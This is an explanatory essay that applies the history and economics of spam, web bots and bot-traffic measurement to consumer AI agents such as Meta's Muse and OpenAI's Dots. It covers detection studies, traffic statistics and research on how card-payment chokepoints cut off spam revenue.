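# What the history of spam and web bots predicts about an internet dominated by AI agents

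## Spam, bots and agents: the basic terms and economics

Spam is unwanted content sent in bulk because sending it costs almost nothing. It became a permanent feature of the internet in the mid-1990s, and since then cheap automated messages, accounts and page requests have flooded e-mail, discussion groups, shops and social networks. Operators responded with filters, tests meant to tell people from programs, charges, rules for automated visitors and checks on who sent a message. The abuse continued, but most of the services stayed usable. In the autumn of 2026 Meta and OpenAI released consumer AI agents, which are programs that browse, write e-mails and buy things on a user's behalf. Programs already generate a large share of web traffic, but a site may have good reason to welcome agents. How well the old defences work on agents depends on who sends them, what those people want and how much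 each attempt costs.

### The terms

A bot is any program that makes requests to an online service, or acts on it, without a person performing each step. Many bots are harmless or useful. A crawler is a bot that fetches pages in bulk to build a collection, such as a search index or an AI training set. A scraper is a bot that extracts particular facts from pages, such as prices, for use elsewhere. An AI agent is a bot run by an AI model, which chooses its own steps towards a goal a user has set. Spam is a kind of content rather than a kind of bot. Bots usually deliver it, but people can too.

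| Kind | What reaches the shop | Purpose | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | The same advertisement for pills, posted as a "review" of 4,000 products | To reach readers who never asked for it | The pill seller |
| Simple bot | A request for the front page every minute | To check that the site is working | The shop, which pays for the check |
| Crawler | Requests for every page on the site, one after another | To build a search index | The search company, and the shop if searchers arrive |
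| Scraper | A request for one model's price every ten minutes | To undercut it | A rival shop |
| AI agent | A request for a television's current price, then for the price-match policy, then a completed refund form | To recover money for someone who bought the set last month | The shop's own customer |

A website operator cannot tell from a single request which of these purposes it serves, because the crawler, the scraper and the agent may all ask for the page for the same television in the same way.

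The agent's errand follows an example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, in which the assistant notices that a recently bought television now costs $300 less, checks the store's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The need for approval matters to the definition of an agent because researchers treat autonomy as a matter of degree. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, included only systems that worked with little supervision, broke a broad goal into steps, changed something in the world beyond the conversation, and coped with loosely worded tasks. In practice, breaking a goal into steps meant using other software at least three times in pursuit of it, without step-by-step instructions. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, also requires memory that lasts from one session to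 the next, and it excludes traditional automation, which has no AI model in control. The price scraper in the table repeats one fixed instruction, so it meets neither set of criteria. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, notes that most agents are still not fully autonomous.

### From 1978 to late 2026

The earliest known spam dates from 3 May 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 3rd*. Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), wanted an audience for two product presentations in California. DEC had few contacts on the west coast, but a printed directory listed everyone on ARPANET, the US government research network from which the internet grew. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* recounts that Thuerk and an engineer, Carl Gartley, worked on the message for a few days and had the west-coast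 addresses typed in. The mail program accepted only 320 of them. The rest ended up in the body of the message, and they had to send it again to the people it had missed.

The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the network, called Thuerk's boss to complain and reminded users that ARPANET was for official government business. Users already disagreed about what counted as "unwanted". Jake Feinler, who passed on the agency's notice, objected that companies with access to the network would gain an unfair advantage over those without it. Mark Crispin, another user, opposed bulk advertising but would not have minded a more technical message from DEC with less of a sales pitch. The message is not typical of later spam, because bulk sending was laborious in 1978. The network also had a single manager who could reach the sender's employer, and Templeton thinks the angry reaction probably kept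 the problem away for many years.

Usenet had no such manager. Many independent servers carried its discussion boards, which were called newsgroups. A timeline by the Internet Society (2017) puts the first large-scale spam there in January 1994, when someone posted a religious warning, "Global Alert for All: Jesus is Coming Soon", to every newsgroup. (The word "spam" comes from a Monty Python sketch in which Vikings drown out the conversation by singing the name of the tinned meat.) Commercial spam followed in April, when Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, who were married lawyers, advertised help with the US green card lottery, which anyone could enter by sending in a postcard. They hired a programmer, whose script posted the advertisement to 5,500 newsgroups. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) says this infuriated people because the script made a separate posting to each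 group, so readers saw the advertisement again and again. Usenet also allowed one message to appear in several groups at once, and reading software would then have marked it as read everywhere.

Users flooded the couple with angry e-mail, and their internet provider closed their account after three days. Other providers did the same when the pair moved to them. A programmer, Arnt Gulbrandsen, wrote a tool that cancelled such postings when someone spotted them, which helped make it acceptable to block spam. Within weeks, people had improvised ways to remove spam from Usenet and exclude its senders. Neither measure stopped Canter and Siegel from founding a company to spam on behalf of other advertisers. By 1997 the US Federal Trade Commission was holding hearings on spam.

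Consumer agents arrived much later and spread quickly. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, at first for adults in the United States. Users message it a goal in its own app or in WhatsApp, and according to Meta it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for them (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). On 21 October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). Setting up an account is a weaker sign of adoption than regular use, but the figure shows that many people were willing to try Muse in its first six weeks.

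OpenAI presented its rival, Dots, on 29 September. At first it was available to subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI opened it to those paying $20 and brought it to the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A Dot can browse, send e-mail and make purchases through the accounts its user connects.

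### The profit condition

Abuse for money pays when the chance of success times the value of a success exceeds the cost of an attempt:

p × v > c

Here p is the probability that one attempt succeeds, v is what a success is worth to the abuser, and c is the cost of one attempt. For spam, an attempt is one message and a success is usually a sale. The same inequality applies to trying a stolen password or creating a fake account.

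Canter and Siegel easily met the condition, if their own figures are right. A Kansas newspaper reported in May 1994 that advertising in thousands of newsgroups typically cost less than $50 (quoted in Knutson, 2019, *Antedatings and Etymological Speculation Concerning "Spam" (Computing)*), or around a cent for each of 5,500 postings. The couple later claimed to have made more than $100,000, or about $18 a posting. By then they were selling the technique to others and had a strong reason to exaggerate, and the $50 probably leaves out the programmer's fee and the lost accounts. But even if the advertisement made only a hundredth of the $100,000, that would still be twenty times the $50.

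In an invented example, a sender pays $50 to deliver a million e-mails, so c is $0.00005. That price is realistic, as *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million* quotes economists who put the going rate at $20 to $50 per million. If five recipients buy and each sale brings a profit of $25 before delivery costs, the sender makes $125 and has $75 left after paying for delivery. The sender would break even at two sales per million. Real response rates have also been tiny, which is why spam needs such cheap delivery.

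Now let the defenders try three things, one at a time.

- A filter stops 80 per cent of the messages. Sales fall to one per million, the sender takes in $25 against costs of $50, and the campaign stops paying. The filter has lowered p.
- Mail services charge a hundredth of a cent per message. A million messages now cost $150 and still earn $125. The charge has raised c, while someone who sends 30 e-mails a day pays about $1.10 a year.
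- The bank that handles the seller's card payments closes the account, and the only replacement takes so large a cut that profit per sale drops to $8. Five sales bring in $40 against the same $50. The loss of the bank has lowered v.

If a weaker filter stops only half the messages, the sender still makes a profit of $12.50 per million and must send six million to earn the previous $75. A defence that leaves spam profitable can therefore increase the traffic it was meant to reduce, at least when senders have spare capacity and a target income. Making spam unprofitable removes the reason to send it.

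Other defences fit the same scheme, some less directly. A CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, adds the price of a solution to c. Proof of work also raises c, by making the sender perform a computation before a service accepts a request. Proof of personhood requires evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds only one or a limited number, so every additional fake account needs another person's cooperation. Quick removal of fake accounts reduces v because each account has less time to earn anything. Sender authentication, which shows what organisation a message came from, does little by itself, but it lets a service keep a record of each sender's conduct. A sender with a bad record must then accept a lower p or pay for a new identity. A published rule asking crawlers to stay away changes none of the three terms for an operator who ignores it, unless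 the site backs the rule with blocking or a lawsuit.

Early writers on spam did not always consider all three. *Enforcing Bulk Mail Classification*, a proposal for penalising bulk senders, divides anti-spam measures into better filtering and higher sending costs, and omits v. *Fighting Spam by Breaking the Economy of Advertising by Unsolicited Emails* (Schmidtke and Hof, 2015) targets the advertised website instead. The mail programs of everyone who had received a given advertisement would each send the site an opt-out request at a coordinated time, raising its costs and reducing its revenue.

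The condition assumes that the sender wants money, but whoever posted the "Global Alert" in January 1994 had nothing to sell. For such a sender, v comes from a conviction or a grudge, and banks cannot reduce it. The inequality also covers only the abuser's incentives and leaves out the effect of defenses on other users. A filter that deleted all e-mail would reduce p to zero, but it would also delete the messages people want.

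### Defensive equilibrium

Because defences have drawbacks of their own, services rarely eliminate abuse. They settle into a defensive equilibrium, a lasting arrangement in which abuse continues at a level that services and users tolerate. For an arrangement to qualify, abusers must still be trying, because a period without attacks is weak evidence of an equilibrium. People must keep using the service for its original purpose. False positives, meaning legitimate messages or visitors wrongly treated as abusive, must be rare enough that users put up with them. The arrangement must also survive after abusers have had time to adapt, which takes years to establish.

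The Computer History Museum puts spam at up to 90 per cent of all e-mail, yet people kept using e-mail. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue, and the true ratio was presumably higher, because the estimate compares American losses with worldwide revenue. Rao and Reiley also note that the losses would have been larger without private spending on anti-spam technology.

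ARPANET after 1978 fails the first test. It was free of abuse because it was small and closed, and this ended once anyone could buy a connection.

### Bots that customers send

For most of this history, a site could treat an unknown bot as a drain on its resources. The main exceptions were search crawlers, which brought visitors. Only a handful of companies ran these crawlers, so a site could follow the crude but workable rule of allowing them by name and blocking all other bots.

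Agents undermine this reasoning because many of them act for the customers the site exists to serve. Suppose the television shop receives 1,000 unidentified automated visits a day, all from scrapers, and each costs it two cents in computing and lost business. Blocking them saves $20 and loses no sales. Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 are agents shopping for real people, and that one of them buys a set on which the shop makes $40. Blocking everything now saves $19.60 but forfeits $40, so the shop loses money by blocking even though agents make up only 2 per cent of the traffic. It could still come out ahead if slightly more than half of the buyers it turned away came back and ordered by hand, but that becomes less likely as people get used to delegating their errands.

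Telling the 20 from the 980 is hard. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents in their index of the market at the end of 2025 do not, by default, tell third parties that they are AI. A shop may also dislike a request that comes from a real customer. The refund in OpenAI's example costs the store $300. The store promised to match prices, but it may have assumed that few buyers would check, and an agent can check every day. A large number of these automated claims would be expensive for the store, but they would not be spam, because each would come from someone entitled to make it.

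Agents, like e-mail, can also make each extra request cheap for the user. Running an agent takes far more computing than sending an e-mail, and an OpenAI executive described Dots to Forlini as "compute-heavy". But the user pays a flat monthly fee, so one more errand adds little or nothing to the bill within the plan's limits. Muse is free, and Meta intends to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The cost of running the models is also falling. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

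One use OpenAI advertises for Dots is to keep looking for leads as a user's small business grows. If a million users each had an agent write to ten likely customers a day, recipients would get ten million unsolicited messages a day, each written for its reader, and no user would have sent in bulk. Canter and Siegel's provider could stop their campaign by closing one account. The agents' messages would come from a million accounts, most of them belonging to people who had done nothing that Usenet users in 1994 would have considered spamming.

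## Counting bots: what traffic studies measure

Published figures for bot traffic rely on software to classify billions of requests, so errors in that software affect the figures. They also depend on whether the company counted page requests, all requests, visits or accounts. Much of the disagreement between figures comes from that choice.

### How a site classifies a request

A web request normally carries a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software sending it. OpenAI's training crawler uses the name GPTBot, while a person's browser may give Chrome and a version number. The name can be false. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) reports that a significant portion of requests bearing the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from other sources.

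The site can then check the network address. Some AI companies publish the addresses their crawlers use, and an address in a data centre suggests a program, since few people browse from data centres. But some agents run in a browser on the user's computer, so their requests come from the user's home connection.

The way software opens an encrypted connection is another clue. Software proposes encryption methods in a characteristic order, so a site may notice that a supposed copy of Chrome connects like a simple download tool. Li, Azad and colleagues relied on such contradictions in *Good Bot, Bad Bot* (2021). They set up 100 "honeysites", built only to attract and record bots, and in seven months received 26.4 million requests from more than 287,000 addresses. Over 86 per cent of the bots claimed to be Firefox or Chrome but were basic tools. More than half of the requests tried to guess passwords,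 probe the site's software or exploit a flaw in it.

If the visitor's software runs the scripts on a page, the site can also record a browser fingerprint: the combination of screen size, fonts, time zone, processor cores and similar details. After that it can watch behaviour, such as the pace of requests and the way the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer. The site, or a security company it hires, combines the evidence into a score and decides how high a score marks a bot. (Some operators also sign their requests, which is better evidence of identity but voluntary.)

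A stricter threshold catches more bots but also obstructs more people. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a University of Bamberg study that found "soft" block rates of 7 to 15 per cent because detectors mistook real traffic for bots.

### How well fingerprints identify agents

Agents are harder to catch than the honeysite bots because most operate a real browser. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. They built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and gave each visitor a separate copy so they knew which visitor had produced each trace. Each agent made 1,000 runs, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers.

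Wang and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify the visitor. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most members of each group and rarely puts outsiders in it. With browser fingerprints alone, it scored 0.82, largely because three of the agents shared fingerprints. With behaviour alone it scored 0.999, and with both it scored 1. The differences in behaviour were obvious. The students' pointers travelled across the screen, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked.

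A real site has pages that the classifier has never seen. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, it scored only 0.63 to 0.80 using behaviour alone. Adding browser fingerprints raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97, but this may overstate how well the method works, since the agents ran on a few laboratory or company machines while the students used their own. An agent working in a customer's own browser could share the customer's fingerprint.

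*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents with 30 people and three conventional crawlers on a site of seven short pages. A classifier identified 86 per cent of visits correctly from request timing alone, and 77 per cent from the encrypted handshake. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were so similar at the network level that the classifier never recognised Gemini from that evidence. When it had behavioural data, it told all the agents and people apart without a mistake.

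That perfect score was partly a result of the laboratory setup. Four of the six agents skipped the final page in all 30 of their runs, while the human participants were told to complete every page, and the classifier's evidence included which pages each visitor had opened. The participants also all used one laptop, to protect their privacy, so the network features that identified humans were partly features of that laptop. Kang and colleagues repeated the test without the features most likely to reveal the machine, and the network scores fell only slightly, but the behavioural data still showed which visitors had skipped the final page.

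Sites also benefit from classifying visitors early, before serving them much. After three requests, Kang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score just above 0.6. Wang and colleagues' combined method needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance. Both classifiers chose from a fixed list of visitors, so they would have mislabeled any agent not on it. Undergraduates are a poor stand-in for the public, because customers who use a password manager, or who navigate by keyboard because of a disability, also produce little typing or pointer movement.

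Wang and colleagues also tested Cloudflare's free AI-bot controls, which are already widely used. Cloudflare's network sits in front of more than a fifth of the web. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots and probably identified itself. The other six agents finished their tasks. Comparing the controls with Wang and colleagues' own classifier is a little unfair to Cloudflare, because they had trained the classifier on these same agents and did not test Cloudflare's paid product. Still, a small site using the free controls would have missed most of the agents, and any traffic count that relied on declared names would have recorded them as people.

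### The main counts and their denominators

Four companies supply most of the published figures, and all four sell protection against bots. Cloudflare publishes a live count. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people, and Tom's Hardware then reported the count in *Bots have now passed human traffic online* (2026). FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025) gives an earlier and broader Cloudflare figure, and *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, breaks down the company's crawler traffic by purpose. Ticong's *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise* (2026) summarises the annual report on "bad bots" from Thales, a French technology group. HUMAN Security and Akamai count traffic on their own platforms.

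| Counter | Source | Period | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Tom's Hardware | June 2026 | 57.5% bots | Requests for HTML pages |
| Cloudflare | FlowingData | September 2025 | About 30% bots | All web traffic |
| Cloudflare | Weiss and colleagues | June 2026 | 52% for AI training | Requests from crawlers of identified purpose |
| Thales | Ticong | 2025 | 53% bots, including 40% "bad bots" | Web traffic the company observed |
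| HUMAN Security | HUMAN Security | December 2025 | 1.7% agents | AI-driven traffic |

The first two rows appear to have different denominators, so the sharp rise from one to the other may not reflect growth in bot traffic. FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) put them side by side and raised the possibility that bots would reach 90 per cent in another year. The HTML measure counts only requests for the document that holds a page's text and structure. It leaves out the pictures, scripts and style files that a person's browser fetches next. Suppose that 57 bots and 43 people each open one page, that the page needs 49 further files, and that only the people's browsers fetch them. Bots then make 57 per cent of the HTML requests but less than 3 per cent of all requests (57 of 2,207).

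The HTML measure is rough. Thubron, in *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*, put it at about 56 per cent, with a reading as high as 62 per cent in the same week. Rynne Whitnah, a technical lead quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?*, thinks that Google's cached copies of pages lower the human count, because people can read them without visiting the site. The measure probably also misses some bots, since some sites now offer AI models a plain-text version, and a bot that reads it makes no HTML request.

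The third row can be misread in a different way. Weiss and colleagues report that training accounts for 52 per cent of crawler requests, up from 22 per cent in spring 2025, and that more than half of internet traffic is non-human. Some press reports have combined the two figures and concluded that AI training makes up half of all traffic. The true share must be far smaller, because crawlers are only one kind of bot. Cloudflare's review of 2025 put all AI bots together at an average of 4.2 per cent of HTML requests, according to VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data*. Specialists also confuse different measures. Wang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare finding that AI bots visited 38.7 per cent of the million most popular websites in 2024, and shortly afterwards give the same number as the bots' share of web traffic.

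HUMAN Security's best-known figure is that agent traffic grew by 7,851 per cent in 2025, to about eighty times its starting level, which was almost nothing. The company's other figures imply that agents supplied less than 3 per cent of that year's growth in AI-driven traffic, while training crawlers supplied about two-thirds. If total AI-driven traffic in January is set at 100, crawlers made up about 90 and scrapers about 10. By December the total was 287, with 212 from crawlers, 69 from scrapers and 5 from agents.

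The company's chief executive, Stu Solomon, nevertheless told MediaPost (*Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, 2026) that agents produced about 2 per cent of the online traffic it observed, and that about half of all traffic was automated. These figures cannot both fit the report, because if agents were 1.7 per cent of AI-driven traffic, which was only part of the automated half, they were less than 0.9 per cent of the total. Solomon probably meant that agents produced about 2 per cent of AI-driven traffic.

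Akamai, which also runs a large network, reported that AI bots made up only about 1 per cent of its bot traffic in 2025. Early the next year, Akamai (2026) reported that AI bot traffic had risen by more than 300 per cent since the company began tracking it, but that agent traffic had fallen in nearly every industry since the November sales. Akamai attributes the fall to websites that give agents too little precise information, but the end of the holiday shopping season seems a simpler explanation. All of these counts predate Muse and Dots, so they are a poor guide to how many agents visit websites now.

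### Whether bots passed people "for the first time"

Prince had expected the crossover in 2027, but on 3 June 2026 he announced that it had happened "for the first time in the Internet's history". Cloudflare's own review of 2025 makes it doubtful that this was the first time. As VPN Central notes, the review found that bots unrelated to AI were making more HTML requests than people at the start of that year. Elkins (2026) reports in *Bot web traffic has overtaken human web traffic, data shows* that the exact day of the crossover was unclear and that Prince considered the data a bit messy.

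Older counts contradict the general claim that people outnumbered bots on every reasonable count until 2026. The security company Incapsula measured visits to its customers' websites and put bots' share at 51 per cent in 2012, 61.5 per cent in 2013, 56 per cent in 2014, 48.5 per cent in 2015 and 51.8 per cent in 2016. Incapsula counted visits rather than HTML requests, and on different sites from Cloudflare's, so its figures cannot show when bots overtook people on Cloudflare's measure.

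Incapsula became part of Imperva, which Thales later bought, so the 53 per cent in Thales's latest report comes from the same business. It is two percentage points above the figure for 2012 and well below the one for 2013. The customers and methods changed between those reports, and total traffic grew enormously. Even so, these figures are not evidence of a steady shift from human to automated traffic.

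The companies disagree more sharply about how much of the automation is harmful. On Thales's figures, three-quarters of bot traffic is "bad". HUMAN Security found that the rates of benign and malicious automation differed by only half of one per cent. Some of the gap must come from different definitions. According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), HUMAN Security's researchers labelled a scraper malicious if it disguised its identity, followed a known attack pattern or otherwise behaved suspiciously. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* notes that Thales has begun to treat AI agents as a third category beside good and bad bots. This change is sensible but will make Thales's future figures harder to compare with its old ones.

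### One question, twenty requests

Bots can make most page requests even when most people browse for themselves. Sandi Besen, an AI research engineer quoted by IBM, says a single query to a research agent may set off about 20 searches. Suppose each search leads to one page request, and 100 people each have a question. Eighty-five of them look up the answer themselves and open three pages each, making 255 requests. The other 15 each ask an agent, which opens 20 pages, for a total of 300 requests. Bots make 54 per cent of all the requests in this example, although a person asked every question and 85 of the 100 people never used a bot.

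A caption in Elkins's report suggests that a person might browse five websites before a purchase, while an AI service might browse 5,000. At that ratio, one shopper with an agent would generate as many visits as a thousand people shopping without one.

Request share also doesn't measure share of attention. The 15 people in the example read one answer each, and nobody looks at the advertisements on the 300 pages fetched for those answers. A publisher that depends on advertising may lose readers while its traffic statistics improve.

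A count of requests gives each one the same weight, however much harm it does. HUMAN Security found that 77 per cent of agent traffic in 2025 went to product and search pages and only 2.3 per cent to checkout pages. But a thousand requests for product pages may cost a shop a few cents in computing, whereas one checkout with a stolen card can cost it the goods.

### Samples and sellers

The companies that count bots also sell protection against them, so they benefit from reporting a large share of bot traffic. Weiss and colleagues, for example, go straight from the growth of non-human traffic to Cloudflare's tools for controlling it. This does not make the figures false. No outsider sees as much traffic as these companies, and HUMAN Security states that its data cover only its own platform. But the customers of a bot-protection company presumably include many sites that already had trouble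 with bots.

In CNBC's *AI and bots have officially taken over the internet, report finds* (2026), Filippo Menczer, a professor of informatics and computer science at Indiana University, called counts based on user-agent strings "very noisy estimates" that depend on where the measurements come from. His objection to user-agent strings applies most directly to HUMAN Security's breakdown by AI company, and less to its other figures, because the firm also uses behaviour to classify traffic. His objection about samples applies to every figure in the table. CNBC's headline also overstates the finding behind it, that automated traffic grew by 23.5 per cent in 2025 and human traffic by 3.1 per cent.

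The honeysites show how much the choice of sites can affect the measured share of automated traffic. On average, each received more than 37,000 requests a month despite having almost no human audience. If a small shop with 10,000 human page views a month received the same background traffic, 79 per cent of its traffic would be automated. For a newspaper with ten million human page views a month, the same number of automated requests would make up only 0.4 per cent.

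Geography similarly distorts bot shares. Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) lists Cloudflare figures that put bots at 92.8 per cent of traffic in Gibraltar, 76.3 per cent in Singapore and 72.4 per cent in Ireland. Gibraltar has few residents to generate human traffic. Singapore and Ireland have many data centres, and a program running in one can count as local traffic wherever its owner lives.

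### Bot accounts on Twitter

Menczer had already co-written *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017), which trained a classifier on more than a thousand features of Twitter accounts, such as their contacts, language and timing, and estimated that 9 to 15 per cent of active accounts were bots. Twitter maintained for years that false or spam accounts were under 5 per cent. The gap led to a public quarrel in 2022, when Elon Musk cited it while trying to back out of buying the company.

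Both figures could have been right, because they measured different things. Twitter estimated the share of false or spam accounts among the daily users to whom it could show advertisements. That total left out accounts that post through software and never open the site, and an honest automated account that posted earthquake alerts did not count as false or spam. Varol and colleagues estimated the share of automated accounts, whatever their purpose, among active accounts that posted in English.

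Errors in the classifier could also produce such a gap. If 50 of 1,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90 per cent of bots and wrongly flags 5 per cent of people will flag 45 bots and about 47 people. Counting the flagged accounts would give a bot share of about 9 per cent, when the true share is 5 per cent. The overestimate grows as bots become rarer, and the same arithmetic applies to a shop looking for a few agents among its customers.

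Later researchers found that such errors were common. *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tested Botometer, a public tool from Menczer's research group, on accounts already known to be human or automated. Botometer mistook many people for bots and many bots for people, and its scores for the same account changed over time. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-Based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) examined hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots and found no "social bots", meaning automated accounts that pose as people to sway opinion.

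Their result undermines the studies they examined, but it is weaker evidence about Twitter as a whole, because they started from accounts that Botometer had flagged and would not have seen the bots it missed. They also relied on human judgement to recognise automation, which was reasonable when automated accounts mostly repeated themselves but is much less reliable now that a language model can word every post differently.

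## How spam made money and where it was cut off

For years nobody outside the business knew what share of spam messages led to a sale. Spammers don't publish accounts, and the obvious way to measure the rate was to send spam. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured it by getting inside a network that was already sending spam and changing the links in the messages.

### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million messages

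The network was Storm, a botnet, which is a large set of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Infected computers sent the spam, following instructions that other infected machines relayed from a few master servers. Kanich and colleagues infected eight machines of their own, and Storm began using them as relays. As instructions passed through, the researchers' software replaced the address of the advertised site with the address of a harmless copy they had built. People received the spam they would have received anyway, but anyone who clicked reached the copy.

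The main copy imitated an online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a basket, but the checkout button produced an error message before they could enter a card number. Kanich and colleagues counted each attempt to check out as a sale, which probably overcounts slightly, since some buyers would have changed their minds or had their cards declined. They also had to exclude automated visitors, because security companies and researchers run programs that follow the links in spam. These programs came from about a tenth of the visiting IP addresses but made 87 per cent of the non-image requests.

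| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, March–April 2008 | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned for sending | 347,590,389 | – |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | about 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the site by people | 10,522 | about 1 in 7,900 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | about 1 in 376 |

CCIED's *Spamalytics*, the project's web page, rounds the result to one purchase per 12.5 million messages and warns against applying it to other campaigns.

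The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. Hired delivery cost a little under $80 per million at the time, so a merchant who paid that price would have spent about $10 to make $1 of sales. An advertiser working on commission would have done worse, because pharmacies paid 40 to 50 per cent of each sale. That came to less than $4 per million messages, so delivery would have had to be about twenty times cheaper for the advertiser to break even.

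Twenty-eight sales is a small sample, but luck can't explain a gap that wide. If the true average for a campaign of this size was anywhere from 19 to 40 sales, revenue was between about $5 and $11 per million e-mails. Revenue was also low in an older case. ClickZ's *Spam Economics* reports that Howard Carmack, known as the Buffalo Spammer, sent ten million e-mails for a herbal stimulant and earned $10 on each of 36 sales. His rate of sales was about 45 times Storm's, yet he made only $36 per million e-mails. He could live on that because he used accounts opened with stolen credit cards and paid almost nothing for delivery.

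Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, so presumably someone was making money from it. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the botnet's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves, because it went to nearly the same mix of addresses as campaigns that only the owners had a reason to run. Those campaigns spread Storm's malicious software by disguising it as a greeting card or an April Fool's joke. They also had a much higher response rate than the pharmacy spam. About one message in 265,000 led someone to run the fake greeting-card program, and about one in 178,000 led someone to run the April Fool's version. The same spam run could therefore sell pills and recruit more machines to send spam.

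A spammer who owns the botnet has mostly fixed costs. Kanich and colleagues guessed that Storm's software took the labour of two or three good programmers, and sending one more message from a stolen computer cost practically nothing. In the profit condition, c was so close to zero that almost any chance of a sale made a message worth sending. They estimated that their machines had handled about 1.5 per cent of the network, which would put sales for the whole campaign at around $7,000 a day, or roughly $3.5 million a year if it never stopped. Those sales could support a small group of criminals with their own botnet, but paying the market rate for delivery would have ruined them.

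Spam cost its recipients far more than it earned spammers. Rao and Reiley estimate the total cost at $20 billion, against $200 million in revenue for spammers. Harm to end users accounts for $14–18 billion of that total, according to *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million a Year*. Mail companies also needed more than five times the server capacity they would have without spam. It is unclear whose losses the $20 billion covers. The abstract of Rao and Reiley's paper describes it as the cost to American firms and consumers, but a passage quoted in the New Statesman calls it the worldwide cost. If the figure is worldwide, the harm was about 100 times the revenue; if it covers only American losses, the ratio may be higher. Either way, a defence that removed the revenue could prevent losses many times larger than what the spammers lost.

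### Thirteen banks

By 2010 most spammers had moved from running shops to working on commission for sales programmes that supplied the website, took the payment and arranged delivery. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced everything these businesses needed. Over three months they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, visited the sites, grouped them by programme and bought goods with prepaid Visa cards.

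One of the spam e-mails that researchers followed advertised Viagra and came from a botnet called Grum. The link used a domain name registered in Russia, with a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. The order arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

Most of these links were easy to replace. One Russian registrar had sold almost 40 per cent of the spam-advertised domain names, but spammers could buy a new name elsewhere for under a dollar. Access to infected computers in Asia cost $5 to $10 per thousand. Merchant accounts, which let a shop take card payments, were harder to replace because few banks knowingly accepted this kind of business and a new account took days or weeks to arrange. Levchenko and colleagues obtained transaction records for 76 purchases. The payments went through only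 13 banks, and three of those served the programmes behind more than 95 per cent of the spam. A chokepoint is useful only if there are few suppliers and it is hard to switch between them.

Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) expressed doubt that closing the three banks would end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. That was reasonable, because few people had yet tried a concerted attack on spammers' bank accounts.

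### What happened when card networks acted

In June 2011, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised the fines for banks that served illegal sellers. That November, companies whose products the spammers were counterfeiting began complaining to the card networks. An investigator would first buy something from a spam-advertised shop and use the card record to identify the bank that had taken the money. After the company complained, the card network would tell the bank to deal with the seller or face fines.

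For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues placed 429 successful orders over two years with 40 sales programmes, whose payments went through 30 banks. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. Banks held back around a tenth of a high-risk merchant's revenue for three to six months and could keep it after a complaint. McCoy and colleagues say the forfeited sum could exceed $1 million. A test purchase typically cost a few tens of dollars, though the lawyers and investigators presumably cost more.

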